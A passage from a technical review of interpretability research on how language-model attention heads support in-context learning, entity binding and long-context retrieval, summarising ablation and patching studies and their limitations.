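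Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that followed earlier matches. In Llama, accuracy on the alternating letters fell to 65 percent, almost as low as when they removed the heads. They took this as evidence that the induction pattern itself matters. But at the end of the prompt, the blocked positions are the labels of the earlier examples, where function-vector heads also mostly attend, so blocking attention to them would disable both mechanisms.

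Yin and Steinhardt (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They gave every head in 12 models, with 70 million to seven billion parameters, an induction score and a function-vector score. The top 2 percent of heads by each score were mostly different, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. The scores were still related, since in most models the top heads by either score ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

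The experimenters then removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. They first removed the heads that ranked highest on each score. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept any head in the top 2 percent on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy.

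Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work had favoured induction heads:

- **The measure.** Olsson and colleagues had measured the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. Few-shot accuracy showed the opposite. Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main source of the disagreement.
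- **The overlap.** Some heads with high induction scores also carry task information, so removing them damages both mechanisms.
- **Model size.** In the 70-million-parameter model, the two groups mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. The gap in favour of function-vector heads widened as models grew, and much of the early work on induction heads had used small models.

Only the overlap can readily explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, because they also measured few-shot accuracy and their models were larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. However, Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the heads they removed had high function-vector scores.

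The tasks may matter as well. Crosbie and Shutova's labels always appeared in the prompt, so copying one could give the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from the collection by Todd and colleagues, where many answers, such as an antonym or a capital city, do not appear in the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, removing all induction heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters only able to guess the next token in artificial sequences, while removing the same number of random heads did little harm. A three-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but got much worse.

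Because the comparison spares the overlapping heads, it also can't show which of their two properties makes them useful. It shows only that heads with just the induction property are largely dispensable for these tasks.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, tried to reconcile the findings by splitting few-shot learning into two parts. If the examples label film reviews "positive" or "negative", a model has to recognise that the answer is one of these two words and choose between them. The researchers measured recognition by how much of a head's output lies in the directions of the label words' unembedding vectors, and choice by how much of that component favours the correct label over the others.

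In Llama 3 8B, induction heads mainly helped the model recognise the possible labels. The top 10 percent of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20 percent of heads for recognition, but only to the top 50 percent for choice. Results were similar in other models with up to 34 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly make the set of possible labels available, while other heads pick the right one.

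This account does not fully explain the drops in the table. Crosbie and Shutova counted an answer as correct if the right label had a higher probability than the other labels, even if unrelated words were more likely, so a model that had only lost the ability to identify the set of labels could still have scored well. On the letter tasks, removing induction heads must also have damaged the model's ability to choose between "Foo" and "Bar".

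Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations in October 2026, again sparing the top heads of the other group. They used three models of up to three billion parameters: a standard one, a looped one, and a "grown" one, which starts training with few layers and gains more by duplicating them. As Yin and Steinhardt had found, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement in loss between tokens 50 and 500. This held in all three models.

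However, removing larger shares of induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the looped and grown models than in the standard one. The balance between the two mechanisms therefore depends on how a model is built and trained, as well as on its size. It also depends on the position in the text. With 9 percent of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off as the text went on, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens in the looped and grown models, but function-vector heads still mattered more in the standard model.

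Some function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and continued to rise gradually.

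Yin and Steinhardt think induction may help some heads learn to encode tasks, after which they stop performing it. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with other functions, which would lower their induction scores even though they can still perform induction. The second explanation fits poorly with the finding that function-vector heads without high induction scores still matter a great deal. The first does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

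## Choosing the right item among several

A model given the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" should answer "Ann". A head that copies names could just as easily copy "Pete", so something has to direct its attention to "Ann". The induction rule doesn't help, because a full stop follows the earlier "pie".

### Picking the name that occurs once

The best-known account of such a choice is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the earlier example of composition. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name (here, Alice) a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's average probability was 49 percent.

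To find the heads responsible, the researchers developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only in the input to chosen later components. They took the replacement outputs from similar sentences with three unrelated names. They used this method to trace the circuit outlined earlier, working backwards from the logits. At the second "Bob", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Bob", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both types of head write a signal that the name has occurred before and where it occurred. At the last position, "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, Bob) attend to the second "Bob" and pass this signal to the queries of the name-mover heads, which copy "Alice".

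The name-mover heads copy almost any name they attend to, so which name they copy depends on their queries. The earlier heads mainly pass on the position of the first "Bob", which steers the name-mover heads away from it. When the researchers patched in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with a different position signal, the lead of "Alice" over "Bob" fell nearly as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

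When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, "Alice" kept 87 percent of its lead. But the circuit is still incomplete. They searched for groups of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, and found some whose removal made Alice's lead differ by 3.09 logits between the two, compared with an original lead of 3.56.

The circuit only finds the name that occurs once, which in these sentences happens to be the person receiving the drink. When the researchers added a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, such as "Alice had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time. When the added sentence was about Bob instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. Pete and Ann are each mentioned once, so searching for repeated names would not help to choose between them.

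### Heads that work against copying

Two heads in the circuit attend to "Alice" and lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained this behavior in *Copy Suppression* by studying one of the heads on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 small's earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the context. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

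This head builds its query largely from the token the model is about to predict, whereas an ordinary induction head uses the current token. McDougall and colleagues checked this in the weights and found that, for 96 percent of the vocabulary, the query for a predicted token matched that token's own key better than any other key. For 85 percent, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

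They then removed everything the head did except this suppression and measured

effect explained = 1 − D(suppression only) / D(head averaged out)

where D is the average distance between the altered model's next-token probabilities and the original ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The result was 76.9 percent, a large share for a simple description of one head across general text. The description does not say exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly, and the researchers could only speculate about why training produces such heads.

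Copy suppression lowers right answers as well as wrong ones. The two heads lower the score for "Alice" because the name-mover heads have promoted it, but the reduction is too small to change the model's first choice. If an experimenter removes the name-mover heads, the two heads have less to suppress, so the score for "Alice" falls less than expected. In one experiment on these sentences, this weaker suppression accounted for 39 percent of the compensation for the removed heads. The backup heads described earlier also contributed.

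### Binding items together

To answer the question about pie, a model has to represent that "Ann" belongs with "pie" and "Pete" with "jam". This is called binding. The pairs come from the context, so the model has to represent them in the vectors it computes as it reads.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a matching label, a binding ID, to the vectors of items that belong together:

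vector at the k-th person = f(person) + b(k)

vector at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

f and g represent the words themselves, while b(k) and c(k) depend only on which pair the words belong to. When asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID corresponds to Bob's.

To test this, they took the average difference between the vectors at the second and first countries over many texts. Averaging cancels out the countries themselves and leaves the difference between the two IDs. They then swapped the IDs by adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. LLaMA 30B's accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the people's IDs as well restored it to 97 percent or more, and using random vectors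 of the same size instead had almost no effect.

The IDs also worked in other kinds of text. In a task with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs and inserted ones from different tasks. IDs from texts that listed all the people before the countries gave 87 percent accuracy, almost the same as the task's own IDs. IDs from questions about coloured shapes gave 71 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The method worked better in larger models, but the researchers also found a question-answering task in which the model bound items differently.

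One position can hold information about two entities at once. *Slot Machines* (2026) found largely separate directions for the current entity and the previous one, though the tested models could use information about the previous entity only in limited ways.

### Looking back for the answer

Binding IDs describe what the model stores, but not how attention heads use it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the later steps, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers then ask the model what one character believes a container holds.

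The researchers call the recurring pattern a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the payload is needed. An attention head builds its query from the pointer and its key from the address. When the query and key match, the head's OV circuit brings the payload to the pointer's position.

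In these stories, the copied information is the order in which things appeared. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee the second. If the question is about Carla and the cup, two lookbacks produce the answer:

1. **Binding lookback.** The vector at "coffee" contains the address "second character, second container" and the payload "second drink". The last position holds a matching pointer and fetches "second drink".
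2. **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as the pointer. It matches an address at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself.

The model processes the story before the question, so it stores an address next to each possible answer. A later position can then use these addresses to find the right answer. The standard induction circuit needs only one copy because the later token itself supplies the query.

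Prakash and colleagues confirmed the answer lookback by patching the vector at the last position of one story into another. In the original story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its right answer was "tea", the first drink. When they patched the vector from this story into the original in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the original story's first drink and the wrong answer for both stories. The patch had evidently carried over "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", so by then the vector held the word itself.

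The model used a third lookback when the text said that one character could see what the other did. This lookback retrieved information that let the model answer with a drink instead of "unknown", but the researchers could not determine exactly what that information was.

The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. However, all these stories had only two characters, so "first" and "second" were enough to tell everything apart.

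### Three mechanisms for finding the right pair

Order becomes a less reliable guide as the list grows. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups, each containing two or three items that belong together, and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item:

- The **positional mechanism** uses the group's place in the list, such as "the second group".
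- The **lexical mechanism** uses the word in the question. For "What does Ann love?", it retrieves the item bound to "Ann".
- The **reflexive mechanism** uses a pointer to the answer itself. The pointer originates at the answer's own position, and the model retrieves it through the word in the question.

The reflexive mechanism is needed because positions can't read from later ones. In "Ann loves pie", the lexical mechanism can answer "What does Ann love?" because the vector at "pie" can contain information about "Ann". It can't answer "Who loves pie?" because "pie" comes after "Ann", so the vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about it. To answer that question, the model copies a pointer to "Ann" into the vector at "pie". It retrieves this pointer at the "pie" in the question, then uses it at the last position to find "Ann".

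#### One intervention, worked through

Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. The researchers separated them by patching between two texts designed to make them disagree:

| | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Other text | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. | What does Ann love? | pie |

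They ran the model on the other text and saved the vector at the last position, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. They then inserted this vector at the same place in the original run. The rest of the model could still read the original list, but the information about what to look for came from the other text.

The model's answer after the patch shows which mechanism it uses, because each mechanism leads to a different answer. In the other text, Ann is in the second group. If the vector encodes "second group", the model will answer "jam", which is in the second group of the original. If it encodes "the item that goes with Ann", the model will answer "ale". If it contains a pointer to "pie", the model will answer "pie", which Pete loves in the original. If the patch has no effect, the answer will stay "tea".

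#### What the models did

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of these models on all ten of their tasks. The results were similar across models and tasks. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the answers that matched none of the three predictions came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism indicated, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise.

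The other two mechanisms mattered more in the middle, and their balance depended on the answer's position in its group. The model relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first, as in "Who loves pie?", and mostly on the lexical mechanism when it came last. In groups of three, both mechanisms contributed when the answer was the middle item.

These results fit with the separate directions for order and identity that Lee and colleagues found.

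In this example, "pie" is both what the reflexive pointer refers to and the other text's answer, so the patch might simply have inserted the finished answer. To check, the experimenters changed the other text so that Ann loved cod, which does not appear in the original. Inserting a finished answer would still produce "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to. The patched model did not answer "cod". It did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval, which also shows that the model can answer with a word missing from the context.

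Blocking attention gave further evidence that the two mechanisms differ. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, the answer came first in its group, and the word in the question was blocked from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 percent, as expected if the question word fetches the pointer in those layers. In a case that suited the lexical mechanism, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even when the question word could not attend to any item in its group, because the question word itself supplies what that mechanism needs.

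#### Combining the mechanisms

The researchers put the three signals into one equation that gives each group i a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The w's are weights learned from data, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one group, while the positional term raises the scores of p and its neighbours. With a width of 0.5, the curve is 7.4 times as high at its centre as one group away. With a width of 3, it is only 1.06 times as high, so it barely distinguishes neighbouring groups.

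To fit the weights for Gemma 2 2B, the experimenters ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in a list of 20 groups. They averaged the model's probabilities for each combination and tested the equation on combinations they had held back. The table shows how similar the predicted and actual probabilities were, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Version of the equation | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
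|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full equation's similarity averaged 0.95, which the paper describes as 95 percent agreement. A purely positional account without blurring did worse than giving every group the same probability. Blurring matters even with the other mechanisms included, because replacing the bell curve with an exact position lowered the similarity to about 0.85.

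The researchers fitted and tested the equation on averages, so the figure of 0.95 does not mean that it predicts 95 percent of individual answers. The interventions also create conflicts that normal text does not. When two of the mechanisms pointed to the same item, Gemma 2 2B consistently chose it, so a weak positional signal in the middle of a list need not lead to a wrong answer.

The lists were also much tidier than most documents. Varying the wording of each group made little difference, but adding enough filler sentences between the groups did. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this might help explain why models miss information in the middle of long documents.

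### Marking the correct option

In a multiple-choice question, the options all appear in the context, but the knowledge needed to choose one may come from the model's weights. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The prompt ended with an open bracket for the letter, and the model chose "B".

The researchers suspected that the model marks the right option before it selects the letter. Using QK attribution, they found a small set of heads that attended to option B because of "correct answer" features there. These features matched a feature at the last position that indicates the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads tended to attend to correct answers even without that feature, but less strongly. To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and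 strengthened them on A or C, which changed the model's answer.

The features seemed to come from "1945" and from the question's mention of the end of the war, but the analysis could not show in detail how the model recognised the right date. Knowledge stored in the model's weights probably helped to mark the correct option, and attention then used that mark to retrieve the option's letter, which was available only from the prompt.

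*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also separates choosing an answer from finding its letter, describing them as two stages of computation. It reviews earlier work on "correct letter heads", which attend from the last position to the correct letter and may identify it by its place in the list of options.

In 2026, Luger and colleagues returned to one of Haiku's answer-selection heads to see what it did in ordinary text. None of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. In the examples they analysed, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it, much as an induction head does. The head was active in a sentiment-classification prompt and in a dialogue between two speakers.

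The features involved differed from case to case, so the head might have several separate functions that only look alike. To check, Luger and colleagues compared the "correct answer" feature with other features that marked relevant content. These were almost unrelated to it in the residual stream but close to it after passing through the head's key matrix, which suggests a single, general function. The researchers call that their best guess but are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

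### What the surrounding tokens contribute

In all these accounts, other tokens help the last position find the right item. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether those other tokens need to attend to the item themselves. Qwen3 8B had to repeat a name from its prompt. For example, a prompt might say that Orwell is a friend and then ask for the friend's name. The study used 100 names and five prompt templates.

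In one experiment, researchers blocked the surrounding tokens from attending to the name but let the last position still attend to it. They set the relevant attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the weights on all other tokens stayed the same. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the right person, such as "George" for "Orwell". It had retrieved who the person was but not the exact token, which resembles the split between copying meaning and copying tokens described in the previous section.

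With two of the templates, the model often gave a wrong name or no name. When asked which item in a list was a person's name, for instance, it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". In these cases, the last position's attention to the name had also fallen sharply in the late layers. Restoring that attention to its original strength led the model to identify the right person in almost every case, though not always by the exact name. Letting the surrounding tokens attend to the name in only two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, also helped considerably.

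The surrounding tokens might have helped by storing a copy of the name. To test this, He and colleagues reversed the experiment, letting the surrounding tokens attend to the name but stopping the last position from doing so. Almost all the answers were then wrong, so the surrounding tokens had mostly influenced how the last position used the name, without storing a copy themselves.

Descriptions that fit the person closely were an exception. When "a physicist" followed "Einstein", the last position could sometimes recover the name from the description, although most attempts failed. The profession alone does not explain this, because "a physicist" fits many people. A false description did not help, and neither did "a human", which is true of everyone on the list.

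He and colleagues also tested in which layers the last position needs to read the name, by allowing it to do so only within a limited window of the model's 36 layers. Windows in the first half never worked. In the second half, the most useful layers formed two groups, one around layer 20 and one near the end, with less useful layers between them.

These results fit the lookback pattern, in which a token can help a later position find an answer without storing the answer. But He and colleagues did not look for pointers or addresses, and they studied only one model. Each prompt also named only one person, so the experiments don't show how the surrounding tokens help when the model must choose between two people, such as Pete and Ann.

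## Retrieval heads in long documents

Most of the stories and lists in the previous section would fit on a page, but in a contract or a novel, tens of thousands of tokens can separate a fact from the question about it. To check whether a model can still find the fact, developers often use the needle test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a short statement (the needle) in a long text about something else (the haystack), then asks a question that only the needle answers.

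In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined models' attention heads during this test and found a small group that attended to the needle while the model wrote its answer. They named these retrieval heads. The paper first appeared in 2024, and much of the later work builds on its method.

### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues chose needles unrelated to the haystack and checked by hand that the models could not answer from what they had learned in training. One needle was the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

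For each token of the answer, they recorded where each head's attention was highest. By their definition, a head copies the token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's highest attention weight falls on that same token within the needle. The head's score for the test is

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day" and each of the ten words is one token. When the model is about to generate "sandwich", the head gets credit if its attention peaks at "sandwich" in the document. It gets no credit if the peak is at "Dolores", even though it is attending to the right sentence. A head that gets credit for nine of the ten tokens scores 0.9. The score ignores what the head writes, so a head could attend to all the right tokens, contribute nothing to their logits, and still score 1.

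Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, placing each of three needles at ten positions in texts of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. A head can reach that average by copying one token of ten in every test, or by copying the whole needle in one test out of ten. To tell these cases apart, the researchers also measured how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama 2 7B with extra training on long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test.

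The study covered four model families. In each model, about 3 to 6 percent of the heads scored above 0.1, and fewer than 1 percent scored above 0.5. Between 45 and 73 percent scored exactly zero. The remaining quarter to half scored between zero and 0.1 because they occasionally copied a needle token, so the 0.1 cutoff is a convention and does not mark a gap in the data.

Heads kept their role when developers trained a model further. Scores in the original and modified models correlated at 0.84 after extra training on long texts, 0.87 after training for chat, and 0.91 after conversion to a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward parts. The correlation between model families was close to zero, but this is weak evidence that they differ, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

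*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) counted retrieval heads in models with 0.6 billion parameters before and after continued pretraining. In one design, all the retrieval heads found before this training remained afterwards, and the average number grew from four to seven.

### What happens without these heads

When Wu and colleagues masked the 20 highest-scoring heads in the long-text version of Llama 2 7B, the model scored 63.6 out of 100 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered the scores of all three models they tested to below 50, while masking random heads had much less effect.

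The effect also appeared in questions about recent news articles, which Mistral 7B could not have known from training. Masking 50 retrieval heads reduced the overlap between its answers and the reference answers by about 9 points more than masking 50 random heads. With 100 heads, the difference was 23 points. Masking retrieval heads also worsened the model's answers when it reasoned step by step.

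The researchers saw these errors on the needle test:

- **Incomplete retrieval.** The model answered "Go to Dolores park on a sunny day" and left out the sandwich. This typically began once they had masked the heads with scores above 0.4, which left weaker heads that each picked up only part of the needle.
- **Hallucination.** The model recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, a plausible answer for San Francisco that was not in the text. In these cases the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the input, the usual attention sink. Such answers became more common as the researchers masked more heads.
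- **Wrong extraction.** The model answered with something irrelevant from the haystack. This also happened with no heads masked, when retrieval heads attended to the wrong passage.

The wrong answers were still fluent, so a reader who did not know the document might not notice them.

Wu and colleagues also asked the model to paraphrase text. One passage described the "crystal-clear waters of Virelia's Crescent Lake", which were said to heal wounds. When they masked 100 random heads, the model wrote about the lake's "limpid waters" and kept the rest of the meaning, but when they masked 100 retrieval heads, it described a silver cascade at "Vire's Crest" instead. They concluded that retrieval heads do more than copy word for word. The example is weak evidence for that, because even a paraphrase has to copy an invented name like "Virelia", and a model that fails to copy the name may then get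 other details wrong.

### Finding the passage before answering

The retrieval score counts only cases where a head attends to the token that the model then generates. It can miss heads that contribute earlier, for example by connecting the words of the question to the right passage before the answer begins.

To find such heads, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured how much attention each head gave from the question to the passage that held the answer:

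score = (1/|q|) Σ_t Σ_j a_tj

Here t runs over the |q| tokens of the question, j runs over the tokens of the relevant passage, and a_tj is the attention weight from t to j. If a question has five tokens and each puts 20 percent of its attention on the passage, the head scores 0.2. The head's attention does not have to peak on any particular word, and the experimenter needs to know only which passage is relevant, not the answer. Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories instead of artificial needles.

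In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the top 32 heads on their list made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 on Wu and colleagues' list did much less damage, although that list came from the needle test itself. Only eight heads were on both lists.

The attention of these heads can also be used to search for relevant passages. When the researchers ranked passages of the chat histories by the attention of 16 query-focused heads, the top ten passages included 91.8 percent of the relevant ones. Using the attention of all heads gave 85.3 percent, since most heads only added noise.

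*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that some of these heads can find the answer even when the model reads the document in separate chunks before any question exists, and later reads the question without the document. The researchers compared the heads' queries and keys directly, without position information. In a context of 128,000 tokens, 16 heads of Llama 3.1 8B selected 2,048 tokens that included the answer for 80.9 percent of the questions, compared with 69.3 percent for a standard keyword search. Ma and colleagues describe these heads as token-matching, and in Llama and Mistral as similar to induction heads. So a head on such a list may be a familiar kind of head that also works over long distances.

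### Scoring what a head writes

A head can also help retrieve an answer by attending to a word that isn't in the answer. Suppose a long story mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and someone asks which character lives in France. A head could attend to "Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", because "Tower" comes after "Yuki" and its vector can include information about who lives there. This would not count toward the head's retrieval score, because the token it attends to is not the token the model generates.

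Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore scored heads by what they write. They began with the per-position contribution described earlier, which multiplies the attention weight by the push that the value gives to the correct token:

φⱼ = aⱼ × (vⱼ W_O · u_y)

In their illustration, one head gives 30 percent of its attention to "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki". Another head gives "Eiffel Tower" only 8 percent of its attention but adds 1.3 to that logit. The first head would therefore rank higher by attention but lower by contribution.

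A large contribution is not enough, though, because a head might favour "Yuki" for reasons unrelated to the needle. The researchers therefore subtracted the contribution that an average stretch of background text of the same length would make:

score = Σ φⱼ (inside the needle) − n/(N − n) × Σ φⱼ (outside the needle)

where n is the number of tokens in the needle and N the number in the whole context. Take a needle of 10 tokens in a context of 1,010. If a head gets 1.3 from the needle and 5 from the 1,000 other tokens together, its score is 1.3 − 0.05 = 1.25. A head that adds 0.02 from every token gets 0.2 from the needle and 20 from elsewhere, which scales down to 0.2, so its score is zero. The final score is the average over all the correct answer tokens in tests that the model passed.

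To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues used questions that share no key words with the needle. They replaced the queries of selected heads with average queries, which stops a head from looking for anything specific. They measured the answers by ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. Qwen3 8B had these results:

| Heads ablated | ROUGE-L, 5 heads | ROUGE-L, 50 heads |
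|---|---|---|
| Top heads by logit contribution | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Top heads by Wu and colleagues' score | 0.406 | 0.292 |

The figure was 0.401 without ablation, and ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Applying the older score to the same kind of question as the new one did not help. Ablating the top 50 heads still left the figure at 0.337, so the problem was the literal-copy criterion itself.

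Under the same ablation, the models could still name the country a city belongs to, answer popular trivia questions, and add and subtract. The heads therefore seem to matter much more for using the context than for producing answers in general. Ablating them also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of six models, though by less, so they are not specific to indirect questions.

#### The circularity objection

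The method picks heads that push towards the correct answer, so removing them should lower that answer's score whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues answered this objection by testing the heads at the bottom of their ranking, which they say also contribute heavily to the correct token, but mainly from outside the needle. Ablating the bottom 50 did no more damage than ablating random heads, so it matters where a contribution comes from.

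The control has a weakness because the formula also gives a strongly negative score to a head that reads the needle and lowers the correct token's logit, as a copy-suppression head would. Removing such a head should not make the model worse. The bottom group could contain both kinds of head, so the control would be more convincing if it excluded those that suppress the answer.

Results on other tasks are useful evidence because the researchers had not used those tasks to choose the heads. Removing the top 50 heads lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on stories in which objects change places. The advantage over the older score was less consistent in other models. In both Gemma 3 models and OLMo 3.1, removing the heads with high literal-copy scores reduced accuracy more on the multi-paragraph questions.

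#### How much the written output adds

Gema and colleagues also tried a version of their score that kept the comparison with the background but used attention weights instead of contributions. Ablating 50 heads chosen this way in Qwen3 8B left a ROUGE-L of 0.148, about halfway between the two methods in the table. Much of the improvement over the older score therefore doesn't require measuring the head's output. In two models the attention version did about as well as the full method, and in Gemma 3 27B ablating the heads it found did more damage.

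*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) made a similar comparison in models that take images as well as text. It ranked heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant image, and separately by how much information about that image they wrote. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads were on both lists, and ablating the shared heads had the most consistent effect on accuracy.

Like direct logit attribution in general, the full method can miss heads that affect the output only through later heads. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. They advise treating the heads on their list as important as a group, but not necessarily individually.

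### Different heads for different tokens

These scores all average over many tokens, so they can't show which heads are active at a given step. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Wu and colleagues' criterion to each generated token separately, checking whether each head copied that token from the needle.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads met the criterion at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at some point. The researchers compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 that copied most often. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either group, so 1 means identical groups:

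| Model | Active heads per step | Heads active at some step | Overlap with fixed top 20 | Overlap between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

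With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, an overlap of 0.35 means that roughly eight or nine of the active heads were on the list. The highest possible overlap was 0.65, which would have required all 13 to be on it.

When Lin and colleagues extended the fixed list to 100 heads, the overlap in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.12. They took this as a sign that the active heads do not simply rotate within a larger fixed pool. But 13 active heads can overlap with a list of 100 by at most 0.13, so 0.12 means nearly all of them were on the longer list. The figures are consistent with most active heads coming from a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads, with different ones active at each step and many heads outside the pool active only rarely.

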